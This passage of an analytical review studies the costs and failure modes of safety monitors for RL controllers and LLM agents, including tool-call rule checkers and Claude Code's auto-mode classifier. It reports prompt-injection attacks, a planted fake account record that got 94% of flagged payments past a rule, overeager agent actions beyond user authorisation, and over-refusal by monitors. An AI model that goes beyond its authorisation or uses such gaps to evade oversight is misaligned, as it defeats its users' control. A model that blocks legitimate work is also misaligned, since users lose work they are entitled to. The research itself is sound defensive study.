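*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial that shows the vetoes more clearly. The researchers adapted a similar algorithm to a university's chiller plant and to the plant of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Rule-based controllers from Trane Technologies, their partner, normally ran both plants. For three months at each site, the agent and these controllers alternated daily, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and it kept to the comfort limits about as well as the rule-based controllers did.

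The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied the first set. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. The agent discarded a candidate if

μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions for a reading, σ their standard deviation, u the upper limit and α a caution factor, which the team set to 1.

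Suppose, as an invented example, that the water must not exceed 45°F, and the agent adds σ, the spread of the networks' predictions, to the predicted temperature before checking the limit. For a familiar setting, the networks predict 44.5°F with a spread of 0.2, which gives 44.7, and the action passes. For an unfamiliar one, they predict 44.0°F with a spread of 1.2, which gives 45.2. The agent rejects this second action because the networks disagree more about it, even though its predicted temperature is lower. The agent set aside 5% of its decisions for exploring uncertain actions, but those actions had to pass the same test.

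Luo and colleagues found that they had constrained the agent too tightly. Facility managers can easily tell whether a situation is acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their limits as inequalities, and the inequalities interacted. Sometimes no candidate action satisfied them all, and control went back to the old rules. When the researchers compared the agent's decisions with the old controller's, they found several cases where the old controller had taken an action that the agent would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax the limits.

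These vetoes were very likely wrong, since the plant had run on the same actions before and the agent's model predicted that they were the best available. The trials were too short to test individual changes, so nobody measured what relaxing the limits saved. The comparison could also reveal only vetoes of conventional actions, meaning those the old controller took. It would have missed any good action that the limits blocked if neither controller had ever carried it out.

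Records of conventional operation are generally a poor guide to unconventional actions. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data as the agent, but it had repeated the same settings so often that the networks learned to ignore them when predicting energy use. Choosing the networks' inputs more carefully helped, but they still missed some effects until the team discarded the old controller's data and trained them on the agent's.

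One of the agent's discoveries shows that whether a rule blocks a useful action can depend on which reading the rule limits. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F according to a master sensor. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the master read 43°F, which was colder than necessary. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F. A 45°F ceiling on the chiller's setting would have blocked this, but the engineers had applied that limit to the master sensor's reading and allowed settings up to 52°F. The agent's choice was correct only if the master sensor was accurate. If the master was at fault, the water was actually at 47°F, and the agent had exploited a faulty instrument.

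*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these two trials, which it describes as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It leaves out Google's data centres pending a public primary source showing that the controller there used reinforcement learning.

### What a filter costs a learning agent

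In simulation, researchers can run an agent without its monitor, which no manager would permit in a real building. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) challenge the common belief that a monitor must hold learning back. They consider a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. They prove that an agent trained and run with such a filter can, in the long run, earn as much reward as the best policy that never causes a failure. They also trained a simulated car on two driving tasks, using a filter that simulated the consequences of each action. The car never broke a safety rule, even during training, and it earned as much reward as unfiltered agents on one task and more on the other.

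According to the theorem, any long-run loss of performance from a filter is due entirely to its conservatism. For the car that brakes at 8 m/s², the theorem applies to the monitor that requires 25 metres but not to the one that requires 50. Real filters are imperfect because their designers don't know exactly how the world will respond.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured the disadvantage of not knowing how likely each outcome is in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield starts without these probabilities, estimates them from the agent's experience and updates itself every 1,000 episodes. It normally allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe for a set number of further steps with at least 95% probability. In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it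 in.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned probabilities | 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned probabilities | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned probabilities | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

When looking 100 steps ahead, the learned shield and the shield with the true probabilities were about equally safe, but the agent behind the learned shield earned less than half as much reward. This is unusually direct evidence that a monitor was blocking better actions, because the shield with the true probabilities gave the agent more freedom with almost no added risk, though some of the gap may come from the agent having to adjust its behaviour after each update. Loosening the limit by making the learned shield look only 50 steps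 ahead recovered the reward but tripled the share of unsafe episodes.

Brorholt and colleagues also explain why a cautious shield may never correct itself. Suppose the limit on risk is 20%, and the data so far put an action's risk somewhere between 10% and 30%. A shield that uses the upper figure blocks the action, just as it blocks one known to be dangerous. The agent then gathers no more data on the action, so the range stays wide. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, this even worked against safety. The agent found a mediocre route early on, and the shield kept it there because the alternatives, some of them possibly safer, remained unexplored. To address this, the researchers let the agent pick 5% of its training actions at random from all those available, including ones the shield would block. These unprotected actions are harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on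 a real machine.

A monitor used in training also shapes what the agent learns. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with and without various monitors. One task was to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The results below are for one learning algorithm and a Simplex monitor, averaged over ten agents per row. The researchers tested all the agents with the monitor off.

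| Training | Successful dockings | Violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 47.4% | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 68.3% | 1.1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 83.2% | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for each intervention | 89.2% | 1.2 |

The monitor helped the agents learn to dock, and the penalty trained them to stay within the speed limit. Penalties for vetoes had made Alshiekh and colleagues' robot settle for a worse path, so the effect of such penalties seems to depend on the task. Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by penalizing violations without using a monitor, which is an option only where violations during training do no harm. *Learning When to Act* (2026) found a larger benefit from a monitor. Its controllers learn to wait as long as possible between commands, and when the researchers removed both the monitor and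 its penalty, the average wait when controlling a pendulum fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds.

Some agents came to depend on the monitor. With a different Simplex monitor and no penalty, agents docked successfully in 92% of attempts while the monitor was on and in 34% once it was off. An agent's record under the old limits may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave if engineers loosen the monitor.

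### When refusing is itself dangerous

Monitors for language models usually respond to danger by refusing to act. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that inaction can itself cause harm. If an AI refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle, the car will hit it. They propose replacing refusal with a recovery action, as Simplex does, and train a small language model both to recognise danger and to steer out of it. The model learns from simulated outcomes, scoring each situation by the closest the car would come to a collision if it were steered as well as possible from then on.

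They tested the idea on a simulated car, which a language model steered past obstacles using a written description of the scene. One monitor could only refuse actions, which ended the run. It had the lowest collision rate, but only because a car can't crash after its run has ended, and the car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it detected one it was often too late to steer clear. The car reached its goal most often with the monitor and recovery policy that had been trained together.

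In a separate test, the trained monitor wrongly blocked only 1% of the actions from which a safe recovery was possible. But it allowed 44% of the actions from which its own recovery failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning and no special training, blocked 94% of the recoverable actions.

The simulation favours recovery, because the car moves at a constant 10 m/s and can only steer. A real car braking at 8 m/s² would stop from that speed in just over 6 metres, so stopping would often be a good fallback. The same applies to another of their tests, in which an agent has to remove items from an overfull shopping basket before a checkout it cannot prevent. In most real shops, the agent could choose not to buy anything. The argument is strongest where there is no safe way to pause, as with a car on a motorway or a plant that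 needs continuous cooling.

A monitor needs a plan for when no action passes. Brorholt and colleagues' shield then allows the safest action available and any other within one percentage point of it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that samples several actions and takes the one predicted to stay farthest from danger. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the old rules took over, so even a wrongful veto kept the occupants cool and wasted only the energy that the agent would have saved.

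A learned recovery policy is harder to obtain because it requires a simulator that reliably predicts which actions end in harm. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that no such simulator exists for many of the tasks people now give to AI agents.

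## Written policy rules enforced on AI agents' tool calls

An agent that handles bookings or refunds usually has a written policy, but it has no simulator to predict which actions will end in harm. Developers tend to put the policy's text in the agent's instructions, which agents follow inconsistently. A monitor can instead check every tool call against rules derived from the policy. Several teams have measured how much such a monitor reduces performance by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without it.

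### From a policy text to executable rules

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. A language model drafted rules from the policies of the three businesses in τ²-bench (a shop, an airline and a phone company), and people then corrected them by hand. The final 45 rules cover 43 tools in 583 lines of code. They include only the parts of the policies that software can enforce on a tool call.

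A rule can be a permit, a requirement or a prohibition. LeanGuard denies any action for which no permit holds. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a prohibition blocks an action whatever else is true. LeanGuard therefore allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (every check ran without error).

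The last condition deals with missing evidence. Suppose a rule forbids a second refund on the same order, and the record of earlier refunds is unavailable. A program that treats a missing record as an empty one would issue the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the refund.

The agent may exchange an item at the shop only if the customer has proved their identity, owns the order and has confirmed this exact exchange. The order must also have arrived, and the agent must have looked up its status. LeanGuard takes these facts from the shop's database and its own log of earlier events, never from the agent's assertions or text in a tool's output, so an attacker can't fake a confirmation by planting a note that says the customer has already agreed. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

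Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. Like the proofs of transparency, this proof does not show that the rules match the policy, and two of the rules were stricter than the policy.

### The cost in customer service

The researchers ran 278 τ²-bench tasks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a monitor, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. With the LeanGuard monitor, they completed 68.9% when they were told only that a denied call had not gone through, and 70.9% when they were also told which rule it had failed and given a hint. The first drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the second could be (p = 0.21).

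LeanGuard stopped every call that its rules forbade. Without it, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2.0%). When LeanGuard denied calls without giving reasons, agents completed 3.8 fewer tasks per hundred, so using it is worthwhile if a forbidden change is at least about twice as bad as a failed task. When it gave reasons, a forbidden change need only be about as bad as a failed task. Progent, another monitor that restricts tool calls, did worse in the same test. Its agents completed 66.9% of tasks and made forbidden changes in 2.6% of runs, though the increase from 2.0% may be due to chance.

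LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls under the two kinds of denial combined, about 7% of those it checked. Many of these denials made little difference. In 534 cases, the agent had called a tool outside its own set, usually one on the customer's phone, and such calls never changed anything in the unmonitored runs. In another 191 cases, the action had already happened.

Other vetoes had no basis in the policy. The two stricter rules alone accounted for 164 of the stopped calls, mostly through a limit on modifying the same order more than once. A software fault in price handling stopped another 72. Together these were 14% of all stopped calls, and the share of wrongful vetoes may be higher, since a call can break a policy without doing harm.

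The loss of completed tasks came from the shop, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with reasons given. Success rose by about 2.5 points at both the airline and the phone company. The limit on modifications may explain part of the loss, since it applied only at the shop, but nobody reran the tasks without it.

When a denial gave no reason, agents retried 30% of the denied calls unchanged and failed again. Giving reasons reduced this to 22%. The number of blocked actions that agents later completed properly, for example by first asking the customer to confirm, rose from 34 to 48.

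When LeanGuard denies a call, it can also search for a similar one that the rules allow, much as a shield picks the agent's next-best action. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, the search found an allowed alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search only on recorded denials, so no agent has yet received a correction.

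### Agents with permission only to read

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions meant to turn an agent against its user's interests. In a direct attack, the instruction goes straight to the agent, and in an indirect one, it sits in data the agent reads. In this test, the agents were allowed to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything, and nobody was available to approve a change.

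LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%, but it also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents solved 1,918 harmless cases without LeanGuard but failed them with it. In 992 of these, all medical, the first veto stopped the agent from registering the patient, which made most later steps impossible. In another 810, the first veto stopped a change that the agent had no permission to make, such as a booking or a trade.

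The 12.5% therefore reflects permissions that the researchers withheld, and is little evidence of how well LeanGuard judges individual calls. At the phone company, where harmless tasks rarely required a change, task success was 75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Elsewhere, a real business would have to permit some changes, which would probably let some attacks through as well. LeanGuard allowed no changes in the 289 attacks that still succeeded, and the harm was in the agent's reply, such as a misreported bill.

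Denial by default was the first obstacle in only 103 of the 1,918 cases, but it often blocks the most versatile tools. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Nearly half were general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An agent with an unusual solution may well need such a tool, and LeanGuard then blocks the solution without evaluating it.

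### Does a more capable agent lose more?

If rules tend to block better actions, they should reduce capable agents' performance more than weak agents'. The table gives the share of harmless tasks each model completed.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | τ²-bench, no monitor | τ²-bench, bare denial | τ²-bench, denial with reasons | DTap, no monitor | DTap, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
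| 0.8 | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 20.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% | 31.9% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 59.8% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 67.4% | 12.8% |
| 27 | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 18.1% |

On τ²-bench the loss follows no steady trend. When denials came without reasons, the weakest model lost the most, 7.5 points, and the others lost between 1.4 and 4.3. When denials included reasons, the largest model lost 6.5 points, though it was not the most successful model to begin with, and the 2-billion-parameter model gained 4.4.

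Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and both the agent and the simulated customer behave differently from run to run. For the largest model, 43 tasks succeeded only when denials came without reasons, and 30 only when they came with reasons. In 35 of those 43, the agent in the with-reasons condition never received a denial, so the reasons cannot have caused the failure. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 1.4 points in the main test but 4.3 when the researchers ran 100 tasks four times each. A moderate trend in either direction could easily go undetected in data this noisy.

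On DTap the loss does grow with model size, from 9.9 points to 56.8. This is largely because the read-only permissions leave only a small set of achievable tasks. Every model ends up between 10% and 18%, so the models that could have done more lose more. G in the earlier formula therefore rises with capability, but this does not show that the rules misjudge capable agents more often.

τ²-bench is also badly placed to detect the loss of a better action. Its scoring checks for an expected result, so a solution like Opus 4.5's upgrade route fails whether or not a monitor stops it.

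### When blocking raises success

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports that four rules increased the number of completed tasks in τ²-bench's airline tests, where the booking tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the records wrong without an error message. The rules raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with three times as many runs. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test and the gain could be close to zero.

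GPT-4o-mini improved mostly on the 26 of 50 tasks in which a rule blocked a tool call, where its success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. LeanGuard's agents had less to gain, since they made forbidden changes in only about 2% of runs, whereas the airline rules intervened in a third of GPT-4o-mini's runs. The benefit also depends on the tools. In the τ²-bench shop, whose tools already reject many forbidden requests, success was slightly lower with a similar set of rules (57.8%) than without them (62.5%). The difference may be due to chance, but one rule had a bug that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

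The researchers then audited each rule, including a fifth they had left out of the main test. They counted a veto as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution made the change that the rule had blocked.

| Rule | Vetoes | Wrong vetoes | Change in success if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
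| Respect baggage allowances | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
| Restrict basic economy bookings | 18 | 3 | +6 points |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

Overall precision was 80%, but the baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time. Correct vetoes did not always improve outcomes. Removing the passenger rule raised the success rate by a few points, even though all nine of its vetoes had been correct. That gain may be chance, but an agent can also fail to recover after a justified veto, and on one task the agent repeatedly ran into the same denial.

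The audit probably misses some wrongful vetoes of unconventional actions. If a rule blocked an agent's legitimate solution that was not in the reference, the audit would count the veto as correct.

Unlike in LeanGuard, a call goes ahead if one of these rules crashes. The designers wanted to avoid wrongful vetoes caused by their own bugs, which is reasonable for a cheap, reversible booking but less so for a large transfer.

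### Checking for a danger or for a sign of it

Agents often act on information that has since changed. Suppose an agent reads that a snapshot of a database has passed validation and decides to put it into use. Before its command arrives, another program may add a harmless audit note to the snapshot's record, or it may mark the validation as failed, which would make the command unsafe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three checks that a monitor could make just before the command runs.

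The broadest check blocks the command if anything has changed since the agent read the record. A version check blocks it only if that record's version number has changed, which happens with every edit. A condition check confirms again what makes the action safe: the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has already put it into use, the policy allows it, and the data are intact.

The researchers tested the checks on sixteen operations in PostgreSQL, a real database system, and timed each interfering change to happen just before the agent's write.

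| Check | Harmless changes that led to a veto | Unsafe writes, all cases | Safe completions, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Any change | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% follows from the choice of test cases, because 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes edited the record and the other 320 touched only background data. In a separate test with sixteen programs making changes at random moments, the version check wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were. The table also compares the checks on a single attempt. An agent that rereads the record and retries would complete many of the actions that the version check blocked, but with a delay.

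The condition check missed hazards that its conditions did not mention. Zheng and colleagues added five of these, such as an expired approval or a second key rotation already under way, and the check allowed the action in every trial. The version check stopped the three that involved an edit to the record. None of the checks stopped the other two, in which the relevant change was elsewhere in the database. In one, a job had begun to use a file that the agent was about to delete. In the other, a shared quota had run out.

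The researchers first changed the deletion rule to require that nothing else refer to the file, but this failed whenever another program was adding a reference at the same moment. They then made both programs wait for the same lock, which prevented every unsafe deletion in 100 trials and added a delay of about 0.2 milliseconds.

A changed version number suggests that an action may be dangerous, while a failed validation identifies a specific reason. A rule that checks for specific reasons wrongly blocks fewer actions, because harmless actions often involve a changed version number but no failed validation. However, it catches only the dangers its writers thought of, and a version check can also flag dangers nobody listed. Checking for specific reasons is better when the list is nearly complete or an omission would do little damage. Otherwise, a designer could keep the version check and have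 the agent reread the record when the number has changed.

The explanation for a veto can also give either a sign of possible danger, such as a changed version, or the reason the action is unsafe, such as a failed condition. When a dangerous change had occurred and the agents were told only that the version had changed, they retried the same unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. They retried it in 26.6% of cases when they also received the current state of the record, and in 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed.

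Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in bank payments. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. One rule flagged any payment without an earlier approval. It caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. A second rule, which flagged only payments to recipients missing from the customer's account records, caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 6 of the 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless runs, including other models' recordings, the second rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the first. However, an unknown recipient is only a sign of fraud, and the second rule would flag every first payment to a new supplier.

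Both studies show that a rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. When Zheng and colleagues let the agent supply the version number, the version check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases because some models often gave the wrong number. In Kekatos and colleagues' test, an attacker could get 94% of the flagged payments through by adding one line that looked like an account record. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by trusting a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the planted lines and added no false alarms.

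### Why published false-positive rates differ

Published rates for agent monitors run from about 1% to 80%, but they count different things.

AEGIS, by Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), searches tool calls for 22 patterns associated with attacks. It blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls chosen to resemble production work. All six were database queries containing an OR condition, which attackers also use to extract data. The remedy is to exempt the database tool from that pattern. An agent that writes more elaborate queries than those in the sample would presumably be blocked more often.

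*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns limits from an agent's past legitimate runs and flags whatever falls outside them. For example, forwarding an e-mail and then deleting it may mean that an attacker is covering their tracks, although a tidy user might ask for the same thing. Such a method could be expected to block unconventional actions most of all. To limit this, the system checks calls that the learned patterns cannot settle against a list of trusted values, then has a language model compare them with the user's request. It allowed about 95% of harmless runs on benchmarks whose tasks are mostly routine.

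Kekatos and colleagues report a much higher figure. Their five general rules, which cover deletions, disabled protections, payments, messages and device settings, flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs.

| Monitor | Unit | Harmless cases | Blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | One tool call | Selected to resemble production work | 1.2% |
| Agent-Sentry | Whole run | Tasks from two benchmarks | About 5% |
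| Kekatos and colleagues' five rules | Whole run | AgentDojo tasks | 29.3% |
| The same five rules | One record of an agent's behaviour | Safe records from another benchmark, R-Judge | 16.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues' version check | One database write | A harmless change before every write | 80% |

The unit alone can make a large difference. If a monitor wrongly blocks a share f of calls, and its errors are independent, the share of runs of n calls that it interrupts at least once is

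1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If wrongful vetoes were independent, a rate of 1.2% per call would interrupt 3.6% of three-call runs and 30% of thirty-call runs. The true share would usually be lower because real errors cluster: an agent whose work needs OR conditions will write many of them. Even so, a long-running agent can meet a wrongful veto in a large share of its tasks when the rate per call is low.

The unit does not account for most of the 29.3%, because many AgentDojo runs are short. The test set accounts for more of it. Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval, but the user in AgentDojo sends only one message, so no approval can occur. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 79.2% of harmless runs in banking, where ordinary work consists largely of payments, and 11.1% in travel. In recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the customer had explicitly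 agreed before the change in 52.5% of runs, so the same rules could have distinguished approved actions from unapproved ones there.

Kekatos and colleagues also worked entirely from recordings, so their rules never blocked anything, and the 29.3% does not measure how many tasks would fail. Whether a blocked call makes a task fail depends on what the agent does next. In Ray's live reruns, the gate that blocked 78% of calls lowered task success by only about 7 points. In a paired comparison of 389 cases, that gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on.

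## The permission check in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode it asks the user before most of these actions, and users accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Hospital prescribers have similar trouble with drug alerts.

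In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a monitor makes permission decisions instead of the user. Anthropic warned in the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that auto mode might occasionally block harmless actions. In August auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

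### Fixed rules, then a model

Fixed rules settle most tool calls. They allow tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. They also allow edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the call.

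The classifier's rules are in ordinary English. At launch, they included more than twenty block rules, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or bypass other people's review. They also included exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. The classifier checks a call against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user has authorised.

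Auto mode is therefore a hybrid. Fixed code decides which calls need a review, and a model interprets the rules for those that do. The model can judge a script by its contents, whereas a fixed pattern might match only the command that starts it. Sankar and colleagues proved in advance what LeanGuard would block, but nobody can do this for auto mode, and its verdicts on the same call can vary. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode identical calls in three separate runs, and any two runs agreed on 95% to 96% of them.

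### The trade-off between the two stages

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reviews the call step by step, and its second decision is final. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

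| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful vetoes but more than doubles the number of overeager actions missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. If, hypothetically, 10 in every 10,000 calls were overeager, the second stage would release about 810 harmless calls and let through one more overeager action. That would be worthwhile unless the overeager action were roughly 800 times as bad as a wrongful veto. At that rate, only about one in six of the vetoes remaining after both stages would be correct.

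The miss rates are much less certain than the false-positive rates. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a large sample, but from a single company whose staff probably use Claude Code in similar ways. If the 10,000 calls include some that the fixed rules approve without review, the false-positive rate per reviewed call would be higher.

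The earlier formula for runs of many calls shows what 0.4% means over a long session. If the classifier checks 300 calls and its errors are independent, the expected number of wrongful vetoes is 1.2, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

For 500 calls, the expected number of wrongful vetoes is 2, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The first stage alone would wrongly block 25 or 26 of the 300 calls. Real errors tend to cluster, so more sessions than these figures imply would probably have no wrongful vetoes, and a few would have many.

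### Why unexpected solutions suffer most

Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who writes "clean up my branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a project) has not authorised the agent to delete a batch of them. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise the agent to act. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an approval must also name the specific thing that makes an action dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, unless the user also identifies the branch.

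This matters only when a call matches a block rule, so an agent can still choose its own way of doing most things. But when a solution matches a rule, the user can approve it in advance only if they have already thought of it. Suppose a user asks why a website is unreachable, and the agent discovers that its address record points to a retired server. Changing address records is a blocked action. The classifier would probably allow the correction if the user had asked for it, but it should block the same correction if the agent thought of it.

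Sharma and colleagues ran into this rule while setting up their tests. To get the agent to propose calls it would not have made unprompted, they put each call in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the user does not write. Auto mode blocked some of these calls, but it allowed all of them when the researchers put the same instructions in the user's message.

The classifier also lacks evidence that might justify an unusual action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but in the original design it does not receive the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not argue for a bad action, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in them. An agent that has looked up a job and confirmed that it belongs to the user therefore cannot show the classifier what it found. Anthropic accepts this drawback,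 and its tests support the choice, since the classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it received the full record.

Applying the authorisation rule more strictly would probably cause more wrongful vetoes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed changes) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A version that received tool calls but not the user's messages missed the fewest overeager actions, though it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

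Anthropic did not separately measure the false-positive rate for unexpected solutions, which could be high even though the overall rate was 0.4%. If the 10,000 calls had included 100 that were unconventional and better, and the classifier had blocked 30 of those, as in the invented example at the start, and wrongly blocked 10 of the other 9,900, the overall rate would still be 0.4%.

### What a wrongful veto costs

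After a veto, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without evading the block, then continues working. Anthropic says a wrongful veto therefore leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path.

That is a good argument when the work is routine, because the second path is then often as good as the first, and G in the earlier formula is little more than the time lost. But if the blocked action was much better than the alternatives, retrying does not recover the difference, and Anthropic gives no figures on how good the alternatives are. Anthropic also notes that in most sessions the reason given for a block is only the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Zheng and colleagues' agents retried unsafe actions far less often when they learned which condition had failed, so a fuller reason might help here too.

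If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides on the next action. At launch, a run with no user present ended at that point, but now only the call fails and the agent continues. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block three given calls in a row about once in 16 million times. Three wrongful blocks in a row therefore almost certainly have a common cause. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it treats a company's own code repositories as outside destinations until someone lists them as trusted.

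The agent cannot override a veto, but the user can clear most vetoes by explicitly approving the action, adding an exception or listing a trusted destination. A few rules, mainly those against sending data outside, apply whatever the user says. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves to get past these rules.

Anthropic has also changed the default rules. In March the rules blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, but by November they allowed it. Over the same period Anthropic added many prohibitions, and its documentation now lists more than forty kinds of blocked action. Some changes give the classifier better information. For instance, if a command would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. This can prevent the classifier from blocking a harmless command without letting a harmful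 one through.

### The comparison with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding the human check to auto mode would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

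The difference is too large to dismiss, but the testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each also saw one obviously dangerous command, whereas the hard cases in practice are ambiguous. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks through planted instructions.

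The experiment also doesn't measure how often harmless commands were blocked, so a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would need the share of harmless requests that each side refused, and the post gives neither figure. People refuse 3% of permission requests in ordinary use, but some of those refusals are presumably right.

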